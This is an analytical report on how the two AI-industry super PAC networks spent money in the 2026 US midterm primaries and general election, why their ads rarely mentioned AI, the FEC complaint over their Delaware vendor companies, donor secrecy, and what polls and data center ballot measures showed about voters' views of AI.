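Public First did worse by this measure. About two-thirds of what its super PACs spent before the general election went to races that its side eventually lost. Without the Bores race, the share falls to about a quarter, so the network's poor record mostly reflects its heavy spending on that one race, which its side lost by four points.

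The competitive category is also flawed because its ratings date from October 20 and 23, after much of the money had been spent. Graham looked safe in August but was in a close race by October. In a good year for Democrats, Republicans who lost ground moved into the competitive group, while those who kept their leads stayed out of it. A network that had backed many Republicans early would therefore have a poor record in competitive races even if its choices had been sensible at the time.

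### What research says about advertising

Political scientists can avoid the problem of favorites by running experiments. They randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts, and later ask both those voters and the ones who weren't contacted how they plan to vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

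They found two rare exceptions. Contact long before an election changed some minds, but the effect faded before people voted. Campaigns could persuade people when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who cared about it. Persuasion was more common in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

Most of these experiments tested visits, calls and mail, while super PACs spend much of their money on television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied television advertising from 2000 to 2018 in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022). One of their methods compared neighboring counties in different television markets, which saw different amounts of advertising. They found that ads moved votes, with a much larger effect in races below the presidency,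 where voters know less about the candidates.

The two studies disagree about general elections, but both suggest that money has the most effect when voters know little about the candidates. The effect should be larger still when one side advertises and the other barely responds. An open primary for a House seat often meets these conditions, while a Senate race in which both parties spend tens of millions of dollars mostly does not. Fairshake's results fit this pattern. It lost three of its four competitive general elections, which implies that it won nine of its 14 competitive primaries. The national mood may explain some of the difference.

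### The primaries

Texas and North Carolina voted on March 3. Leading the Future had spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republican House candidates, and all three won, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

One of them, Chris Gober, is probably the Texas candidate whose result the network is most likely to have changed. He ran for a seat near Austin, and the network's Republican affiliate, American Mission, spent about $747,000 supporting him. The affiliate paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf, according to data from the tracking firm AdImpact cited by the Texas Tribune. That could easily have mattered in a crowded race without an incumbent. But Gober was also a well-connected lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, so he might have won without the help.

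The network's other successes in Texas are weaker evidence that its money changed the result. Jessica Steinmann, who received about $511,000 in support, also had President Trump's endorsement. Jace Yarbrough won his nomination when the second-place candidate dropped out of the runoff. Tom Sell won 40% of the first-round vote in Lubbock, more than twice any rival's share, before American Mission spent anything on him. It then spent about $579,000 on his runoff. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the AI groups' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits" who already agreed with them.

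Public First had a harder night, as three of its Texas candidates, the Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer and the Democrat Colin Allred, had to go to runoffs. CNBC's July count implies that all three won. Public First's Republican affiliate had spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz before the March vote and eventually spent a total of $1.5 million on him, according to Citation Needed. Allred had received only about $150,000 by mid-March. He was running against a sitting congresswoman, Julie Johnson, but he had held a House seat in Dallas and had little need for an outside group to introduce him to voters.

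In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who led by just over 1,000 votes as her race headed for a recount. She kept the nomination. This is the strongest case in the 2026 primaries for AI money deciding a result, because the ads could have done so by switching about 500 votes from her closest opponent to her. Foushee also had the usual advantages of an incumbent, so the vote count is not enough to determine whether the ads decided the race.

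Illinois voted two weeks later and had unusually many open seats. Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on Jackson, who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won. According to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), Elect Chicago Women, a group aligned with AIPAC, spent $9.8 million on Bean and one other candidate. If it divided that money evenly, it spent more than four times as much on Bean as Leading the Future did. Leading the Future got less for its money when it was not part of a larger effort, although two candidates in different districts are weak evidence.

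Much larger sums also failed in Illinois, where Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton and she still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. Fortune (2026) described the AI and crypto groups' involvement as "a lightning rod" in the state's primaries. Stratton already held statewide office, so voters had information about her besides the attack ads.

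In May, Leading the Future spent $1.1 million helping two Republicans, Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, win primaries for safe seats in Georgia. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) observed that the network had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, but at the time Jackson's defeat accounted for the difference.

AI money more plausibly changed who entered Congress in a few primaries, such as Gober's, than in the general election.

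### The retreat to safe seats

By Sledge's late-October count, the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into races where control of Congress was at stake. According to WIRED, as cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

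Public First also did less than it had planned. In July, Brad Carson told CNBC that the group would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, but the tracker's total before the election covered only 14. The group's Republican super PAC had by then reported spending $7.4 million over the entire campaign, about half of the $15 million the network had promised for Republican members of Congress. The nonprofit may have paid for other help that does not appear in those reports.

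The AI networks gave up little influence over the results by avoiding contested races. The Republicans' Senate Leadership Fund spent an average of nearly $25 million on each of 14 general-election races. Another $500,000 from an AI group would have increased that spending by about 2%, in contests where most voters were going to support their own party anyway. The same money could pay for a large share of the advertising in a House primary.

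Money spent on a near-certain winner in November can't change who wins. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group spends fairly small amounts on safe candidates to reward their loyalty and improve its win rate. The spending may still earn a lawmaker's goodwill, but a count of victories doesn't measure that.

### The contested races in November

The table lists the main contested races in which the two AI networks spent money. Vote shares are from the day after the election.

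| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Sam Forstag (D) won, 51.5% to 45.7% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) won, 50.1% to 46.8% |
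| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

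#### South Carolina

Graham joined the Senate in July 2026, after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died. She won a Republican runoff in August with Trump's endorsement. Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) described her as heavily favored against Andrews and said Democrats had not won a Senate election in the state since 1998. Sataua put Leading the Future's spending on her at $4.8 million, and the tracker's later total is $5.2 million. About half came from Building the Future, the network's data center affiliate.

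Andrews attacked Graham over this support, calling her "Data Center Darline" and setting up a website under that name. Government That Works PAC, a Democratic-aligned group, ran an ad claiming that data centers were paying for Graham's campaign. A New York Times/Siena poll on October 28, cited by Rouhandeh, had the candidates tied at 48%, but Andrews won by more than four points.

Graham lost despite the AI money, and it may have hurt her. Data centers were unpopular, and her case is close to an exception Kalla and Broockman found, in which a campaign can persuade voters by publicizing an opponent's unpopular position. Andrews could cite the spending as evidence that Graham had taken the industry's side. But Graham had already said "We need to build data centers" in an August debate, so Andrews could have run on the issue without the spending.

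Republicans also lost Senate seats in Kansas, where White found only $81,000 in AI money, and in Texas, where she found crypto money but listed none from AI groups. If Republicans could lose those states without millions from AI donors, Graham could have lost South Carolina without that money too.

#### The House races

In the Florida race, Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent, and Public First supported Singer, a Republican. Public First spent about $1.6 million, roughly six times as much as Leading the Future, including $740,000 against Daniel Franzese, another Republican running for the seat. Much of Public First's money probably went to the Republican primary. It may have helped Singer win the nomination, but Singer did not win the seat.

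In Alabama, Marques lost even though the state had redrawn the district to favor Republicans. Buckhout's district in North Carolina had also become more Republican. After her primary, Axios wrote that she and the two Texas winners were almost guaranteed to enter Congress.

Public First did better in Colorado, where it opposed Evans, the Republican incumbent, who lost to Rutinel. Chris Larsen's super PAC, which focuses mainly on AI regulation, had also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. That money may have mattered more than the ads against Evans, because Democratic primary voters had to choose among candidates from their own party, while in November the national mood also favored a Democratic challenger.

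#### Nebraska

Ricketts beat Dan Osborn, an unexpectedly strong independent, by more than six points. Public First's $270,000 is too small to explain that margin, especially since the group spent it on Ricketts's primary. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election, about 50 times as much, so if outside money from the technology industry helped Ricketts, it was almost certainly crypto money.

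### The Democratic wave

The candidates' party predicts nearly all of these results. Democrats won six of the seven races in the table, including both in which an AI network had favored their side. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two networks, spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost. Including those contests, Democrats won 10 of 11 races.

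Democrats were doing well almost everywhere. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reported on the morning after the election that they had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, the party's most since 1993.

The largest party committees had results just as lopsided. According to PaidForPolitics, 3% of the Senate Leadership Fund's general-election spending backed winners, compared with 100% for WinSenate, its Democratic counterpart. In House races, the shares were 4% for the main Republican super PAC and 91% for the Democratic one. These percentages don't measure how skilled each committee's staff were.

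Across all groups, 44% of outside money in the general election backed winners, but the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. Both figures can be right because donors often gave modest sums to favorites, who won, and far more to close races that Republicans lost. The 69% does not prove that money wins elections, because stronger candidates usually attract more of it.

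Judging Leading the Future fairly would require comparing Graham and Flint with Republicans in similar states and districts who had no AI money behind them. If the AI-backed candidates lost more ground since the previous election than the others, that would suggest the support hurt them. If they lost less, the advertising may have helped even though they were defeated. Because so few AI-backed candidates were in close races, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

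### What the networks said about their results

Leading the Future took credit for its early wins. After the March primaries, its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said the network was "proud to back three successful candidates" who would champion innovation in Congress. The following month, Zac Moffatt told Fox News that the network's candidates would "help deliver real results". Fox News wrote that the network's money had helped Bean defeat several far-left opponents and had put Buckhout ahead of a crowded field. Buckhout, one of the three candidates Hunt referred to, lost in November.

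Those claims are plausible for an open primary like Buckhout's, where $500,000 can buy a lot of attention. The claim about Bean needs more qualification because Elect Chicago Women spent so much. In July, when Leading the Future's win rate was highest, Axios judged that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

The November results are poor evidence that voters preferred one network's AI policy to the other's, because most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Leading the Future lost its most expensive general-election race, and three of its four candidates in the contested races with clear results lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported, but Singer and Marques, whom Public First had supported, also lost.

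## What the advertisements said and what the filings left out

Public First's network spent more than $950,000 supporting Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, in her June primary. The group told a reporter that Maloy had "worked the issue" of AI regulation. But Wieder's *'I got crushed'* reports that an ad supporting her quoted President Trump saying that she "will never let you down". The quote gave voters no indication that the spending was related to AI.

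Maloy's opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected the spending had more to do with old-fashioned politics than with technology, because Public First co-founder Chris Stewart had preceded Maloy in Congress. Voters had little evidence to help them decide between the two explanations.

### What the ads were about

Before the March primary in Texas, American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, spent about $372,000 airing an ad that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune reported that the ad's closest reference to AI was Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". In an ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, the group promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support law enforcement and make life more affordable.

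Think Big, the same network's Democratic affiliate, meanwhile told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". Public First's super PACs also took both sides on Trump to suit their audiences in Texas, where Defending Our Values advertised for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy advertised for the Democrat Colin Allred. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that none of these ads for Gober, McAdams, De La Cruz and Allred mentioned AI. Another ad funded by an AI super PAC praised Val Hoyle, the Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies.

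These examples are typical. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative news group Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune reported much the same of most of the AI groups' ads in Texas, and Wieder wrote in June that both networks had "largely shied away" from the subject. The main exception was Manhattan, where both sides ran ads about Alex Bores's AI law.

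Defenders of such ads usually say that any political group talks about whatever moves voters. Few people choose a member of Congress because of AI policy, and Trump was the main subject of the campaign. He appeared in 57% of all federal ad airings in the cycle, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*. Several candidates also discussed AI openly elsewhere. Steinmann's website has a section on it, and Allred's has a chatbot that answers questions about his AI plans.

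Critics are more concerned about what candidates learn from the spending. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Tribune that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf, and that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry". Tiffany Muller, who runs End Citizens United, said the AI groups were "expecting a return on that investment". If they are right, winning candidates take office knowing what the donors want, and many of their voters are unaware that the donors were involved.

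The defense is more convincing for Public First than for Leading the Future. Polls cited by Public First's supporters show majorities in both parties wanting more regulation, so the group had little to lose by mentioning AI. It probably focused mostly on other subjects because it thought they would win more votes. Leading the Future had an additional reason to avoid mentioning AI, because many voters distrusted it and opposed data centers. The defense also does not explain the committees' names. A group can run an ad about Trump and still use a name that indicates what its donors care about, but "American Mission" and "Jobs and Democracy" do not indicate this.

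### Data centers in the fall

Leading the Future's network became more open about data centers late in the campaign. At the end of August, its nonprofit, Build American AI, began promoting them in battleground states (Curi, 2026, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*). The nonprofit said it had $50 million for such campaigns (Moore, 2026, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*). These issue ads made the industry's case to voters without necessarily telling them which candidates the industry supported.

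In mid-October the network's data center super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for Darline Graham in South Carolina. FEC reports do not include the text of ads, so they do not show whether the group made data centers part of its case for her.

Voters also had no filing that named the group's donors, and Transformer's tracker still showed no receipts on December 1. Citation Needed says the group drew on the same main backers as the rest of the network. That is probably right, but voters could not confirm it from the group's own reports before the election.

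### Two companies in Delaware

Leading the Future's super PACs disclose what they spend on each candidate, but their reports give little idea of who did the work. By the end of April, American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, or 94% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Think Big had paid $6.5 million, or 97% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants.

Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website, and no other federal committee had reported paying either, according to a complaint Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed with the FEC on May 5. Summit Ridge's one other known client was American Mission Florida, the state committee that Leading the Future funded to support Byron Donalds.

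By late October, American Mission had reported paying Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had reported paying Lantern $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting for The Intercept. The combined $38.7 million covered more than advertising. Think Big also reported paying Lantern for polling, research, several kinds of consulting and payment processing fees. Of the $6.5 million that Lantern had received by April, about $1.5 million was for work other than independent expenditures.

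The reports therefore omit the names of the pollsters, consultants, ad makers and media buyers, and what each of them charged. This matters mainly because of the rules on coordination. A consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC can pass the campaign's plans to the super PAC, whose spending may then no longer be independent. Reporters and rival campaigns often look for shared vendors in FEC reports, but they cannot find them there if every payment goes to the same new company. The complaint does not accuse the super PACs of coordinating with any candidate.

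Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, suggested to The Intercept that some vendors may not want the public to know they work for these super PACs. A Democratic consultant, for example, might lose clients for working with a network that also supports Trump's allies.

### The complaint and the rule behind it

Federal law, at 52 U.S.C. § 30104(b)(5)(A), requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. It must also give the address, date, amount and purpose. A committee usually does not have to name the firms that its own vendors hire. The FEC allowed this in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, which had a media consultant. The commission relied on three facts:

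- the consultant was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it;
- the two had negotiated their contract at arm's length;
- the consultant expected to have other clients.

Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern don't qualify. They appeared soon after the super PACs did, seem to work only for Leading the Future's committees, and supposedly provide services that normally come from several specialized firms. In its complaint, the group calls them "payment clearinghouses" and asks the FEC to investigate, impose penalties and stop the practice.

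The FEC has acted against this kind of arrangement before. In 2002 it settled with Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate who had paid a phone bank company through his media vendor. The company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke, and Jenkins did not want voters to connect him with it. In 2017 the FEC settled with Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which had used a vendor to hide payments to an Iowa state senator.

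In both of those cases, the FEC established who had really received the money. Campaign Legal Center has not identified a hidden vendor, and it acknowledges that public records do not show whether the two companies have their own employees. Its evidence is circumstantial, but both companies are new, were formed on the same day, have no public presence and together have almost all of the super PACs' business. That is a good reason to ask for their bank records, which only an investigation can obtain.

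The law is also less settled than those cases suggest. In 2022 three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a pro-Trump committee. In their view, a committee has to name a vendor's subcontractors only when the vendor is "merely a conduit" for the money. Campaign Legal Center thinks they misread the law, and its lawsuit over the dismissal was still pending when it filed the new complaint. Even under the narrower reading, the AI super PACs would have had to name the subcontractors if an investigation found that Summit Ridge and Lantern only passed payments along.

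Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment but had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. The complaint covers only this network and makes no allegation about how Public First's super PACs report their vendors.

### A commission that could not investigate

When the complaint arrived, the FEC still lacked the four votes it needs to open an investigation. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by October the agency's enforcement backlog had doubled in a year.

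The FEC also had trouble with the more routine work of publishing reports. A suspected hack disrupted its electronic filing system days before the election, when super PACs had to report new spending within 24 hours. Ten former Republican commissioners cited the outage in a letter urging the Senate to fill the empty seats before Democrats took control. The FEC had been losing experienced staff too.

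A full commission probably would not have settled the matter before November, since the Jenkins and Bachmann cases each ended about five years after the campaign involved. The vacancies probably had more effect on deterrence, because a committee deciding how much to disclose has less to fear from a complaint when the commission cannot act on it.

Greenwood expected the Senate to confirm the two pending nominees, both Republicans. The FEC would then have four members, and an investigation would need all four votes. The complaint would go no further if either new commissioner thought it was too weak to justify an investigation. The commission has until about the end of 2030 to seek civil penalties for the earliest payments, which are subject to a five-year limit.

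### Donors the public cannot name

Leading the Future is the more open of the two networks about who funds its candidate ads. Four people gave nearly all of the money, and their names are in its FEC reports.

Even so, the reports are easy to misread. Campaign Legal Center's complaint and Koltai both put the network's funding at about $125 million, a total that almost certainly includes Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's $50 million a second time under their firm's name.

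Public First's money is harder to trace. Axios reported that its nonprofit, Public First Action, gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter of 2026, when that super PAC was spending heavily on Bores. Koltai found that by the start of November, the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the Public First super PAC. The $24.3 million total is slightly more than the three super PACs spent on candidates during the primaries.

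The money can be traced only as far as the nonprofit, whose only disclosed donor in April was Anthropic, according to Axios. The terms of Anthropic's gifts prohibit spending them on elections, so other, undisclosed donors must have paid for most of the network's candidate ads.

Some of those donors may have good reasons for wanting privacy. Someone who works at an AI company, for example, might worry about being seen to finance its political opponents. But employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC under their own names. The anonymous donors could also include people with a financial interest in the rules. Outsiders cannot check, which weakens the network's claim to speak for the public against a few rich companies.

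Build American AI's donors are also secret, but its known work is issue advocacy rather than paying for the super PACs' candidate ads. Some of that work hid the sponsor as well as the donors, whereas a candidate ad from American Mission gives viewers a committee name to look up. In April 2026, a marketing agency using a brief from Build American AI offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter that draws on WIRED's reporting. The agency wanted people with "left-of-center" audiences, and one sample script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" Viewers would have seen what looked like a personal opinion, with no sign that anyone had paid for it.

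| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| AI in candidate ads | Rare outside Manhattan | Rare outside Manhattan |
| Names of the main super PACs for each party | No reference to AI | No reference to AI |
| Donors behind candidate ads | Almost all named | Mostly unnamed, because $24.3 million came through the nonprofit |
| Donors to the nonprofit | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, except Anthropic's $40 million |
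| Firms that made and placed the ads | Mostly hidden behind two Delaware companies | Not part of the complaint |
| Known undisclosed sponsorship | Offers to influencers through Build American AI | None known |

Voters would generally learn more from a donor's name than from a pollster's, so Public First withholds the more useful information by keeping its donors secret. Leading the Future's payments through Delaware are more likely to break the law, because nonprofits may legally keep most of their donors secret. Donor secrecy is also common outside AI. OpenSecrets tracked more than $1 billion in dark money in the 2024 elections, $350 million more than in the previous presidential election.

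## What voters thought of AI and of AI money

Public First and its allies say most voters want stronger AI rules. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the last weeks of the campaign, industry-backed groups answered that people do not dislike AI enough for it to change their votes. The 2026 polls largely support both claims, which are compatible because someone can hold a firm opinion about AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

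### Opinions about AI and its rules

In a September 2026 CNN poll, more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to Rouhandeh. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a similar figure from a January survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly warned against preemption. The survey focused on six states, five of them Republican, and included a national sample. Asked which of four descriptions came closest to their view of AI, 36% of voters nationally chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". Someone who uses AI every day could reasonably pick "concerning", so the first two answers together overstate how many people are hostile to AI.

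Fewer people were worried about their own jobs. In the same survey, 27% were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and 47% were not worried at all.

Toscano and Stone also showed respondents statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. David Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies can win had more support, with 35% agreeing, 21% disagreeing and more than 40% taking neither side. His statement is close to Leading the Future's own argument, so the network's case has some support among voters. But 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment.

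A Politico poll from April, reposted in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), found that two-thirds of Americans wanted lawmakers either to impose strict regulations on AI or to set broad principles for it. Supporters of Public First would probably choose strict regulations, but supporters of Leading the Future's proposed light national framework could choose broad principles, so the combined figure mainly shows that few people want no rules at all.

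Toscano and Stone asked about more specific policies. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. The second result is a problem for anyone who wants to override every state AI law. It is less of a problem for the FRONTIER Act, because the act mainly limits state rules for developers of advanced models, which the question did not cover.

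Support for penalties also varied with the harm. Around 70% of voters favored major fines if an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist or shut down a power plant, but only 43% did if it gave a student wrong answers.

Many voters would restrict AI more than either network proposes. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October study in which more than half of respondents opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Neither network's stated aims include a ban on building such systems.

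Opinion was firmest on data centers. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed having one built in their area. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported large majorities against a local data center nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most Republicans shared that view but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

### How high AI ranked

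Polls that asked voters how much AI mattered to them gave results from under 1% to 56%, mostly because they asked different things.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, national | October | Most important issue in deciding your vote, free choice | Less than 0.5% named AI or data centers |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states | October | Same | Less than 1% |
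| Reuters/Ipsos | October | Most important problem facing the US | 3% chose AI |
| NBC News | October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers |
| NBC exit poll | November | How big a factor in your vote | 56% said crucial or major |

Voters can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important, and asking about a subject by name reminds them of it. The exit poll's 56% is therefore a good measure of how many voters had data centers in mind, but not of how many would have voted differently without them. Gage describes the question as covering "AI and data centers", while CBS News and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) refer only to AI data centers, so the 56% is probably weak evidence of what voters thought about chatbots or catastrophic risk. CBS News also found that data centers were a major factor for over half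 of voters, but the large networks often share exit poll interviews, so this may not be separate evidence.

The economy came first in the national New York Times/Siena poll with just 22%, which left small shares for everything else. AI tied for 19th. But AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground version of that poll, and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and politicians take all of those subjects seriously.

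Brad Carson of Public First argued that politics depends on "stitching together intense voters", however few they are. Hashim and colleagues compared such voters to people who vote only on guns or abortion. The argument works in very close races. A voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes, so if 1% of voters had switched because of AI, the margin would have moved by two points. Darline Graham lost in South Carolina by 4.4 points. AI could have decided a race like hers only if it also influenced people who would not have named it as their top issue.

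### Does AI money cost a candidate votes?

Politico's April poll tested the effect of AI backing most directly. The firm that ran it is also called Public First, but Politico describes it as independent. Respondents chose between hypothetical candidates, each backed by a different campaign group, and were "much less likely" to pick a candidate whose group wanted looser AI regulation than one whose group wanted stricter rules for AI and tech companies. The article gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unknown.

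The comparison also mixes the effect of money with that of policy. Each description told respondents what the group wanted, and people who favor regulation would prefer the second candidate even if they had no objection to the first candidate's donors. To separate the two effects, a survey would have to describe the same candidate, with the same views on AI, to everyone and tell only a random half that AI executives had paid for the advertising. Neither Politico's poll nor Toscano and Stone's survey did this.

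In an experiment, Toscano and Stone told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up approval of power plants for data centers. They asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for that candidate, then subtracted the share who said "less likely" from the share who said "more likely".

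Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republican-leaning voters nationally were fairly neutral about limits on state regulation, but those in Michigan and Louisiana said they were much less likely to support a candidate who favored such limits. The researchers assigned party and position at random, so the differences between groups are real effects on what people said. But people's answers after reading one fact about a candidate are a weak guide to how they will vote after months of campaigning, and Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating the reported vote-switching skeptically.

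The progressive news site Common Dreams reported in October on another poll, which found AI money more toxic than money from AIPAC (*Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, 2026). Candidates can't tell from this ranking how many votes they would lose from either kind of support.

Most voters did not know about the AI money. In Politico's poll, 9% of Americans had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. When asked which groups were spending the most on the midterms, 29% wrongly named the oil and gas industry, the most common answer. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that many voters do not hold such money against a candidate until they learn its source.

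Some candidates evidently expected voters to find out about AI money in their races. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked* reports that Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois House, said he did not want help from Meta's committee there. In Manhattan, Jack Schlossberg advertised that he had taken no AI PAC money, although Ron Conway, a Leading the Future donor, had given to his campaign.

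### "Data Center Darline"

Annie Andrews's nickname for Graham is the clearest case of a candidate turning AI money against the person it was meant to help. Rouhandeh suggests the nickname might have done little harm two years earlier, when many people still saw data centers as a source of jobs and investment. By 2026 it linked Graham's donors to data centers, which most voters did not want near their homes. An attack on "AI super PACs" would have needed much more explanation.

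The narrator of the Government That Works PAC ad said of Graham that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations." This was inaccurate, since the money did not go to her campaign and the network's known donors are mostly Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. But one of the committees supporting Graham existed to promote data centers, and she had spoken in favor of building them, so she could not easily deny the general point. Rouhandeh notes that Government That Works is itself a dark money group, so voters who saw its ad learned little about who had paid for it.

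It is unknown how many votes the nickname moved. Andrews also told Newsweek that South Carolinians wanted a senator who would lower costs, end the war, stand up to data centers and special interests, and fix health care. The nickname may have helped mainly because it was a memorable way to say that Graham served someone other than the voters, a charge that would have been useful against any appointed senator in a bad year for Republicans.

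### The data center ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, though Reason counted two exceptions.

Most of the measures proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report on two of them. Edgewater, Florida, put a data center ban in its city charter. Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large tech companies that want tax breaks.

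These results are better evidence about data centers than any poll, because voters were making law and deciding the question directly, with no candidate or party label attached. The main weakness is that the places that voted were not a random sample. Some of the measures responded to particular projects, and towns that welcome data centers have little reason to vote on banning them. Still, Gallup and the exit polls found opinion leaning the same way nationwide.

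The measures are much weaker evidence of what voters thought about AI safety rules. A resident may vote against a data center because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, whether or not it is used for AI. Someone can also want AI companies to grow quickly but prefer that they build in another county. None of these votes settled whether developers should report accidents, submit to audits or answer to Congress instead of the states. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms. Her claim has some support from the polls on regulation but very little from the ballot measures.

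### Did AI move votes?

The day after the election, Chow (2026) wrote in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the same day as Chow's article, that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

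Supporters of the backlash view can point to Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Campaigns also acted as if the issue mattered. Ads mentioning AI data centers cost $311 million across 137 races, almost four times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Democrats paid for $234 million of the ads.

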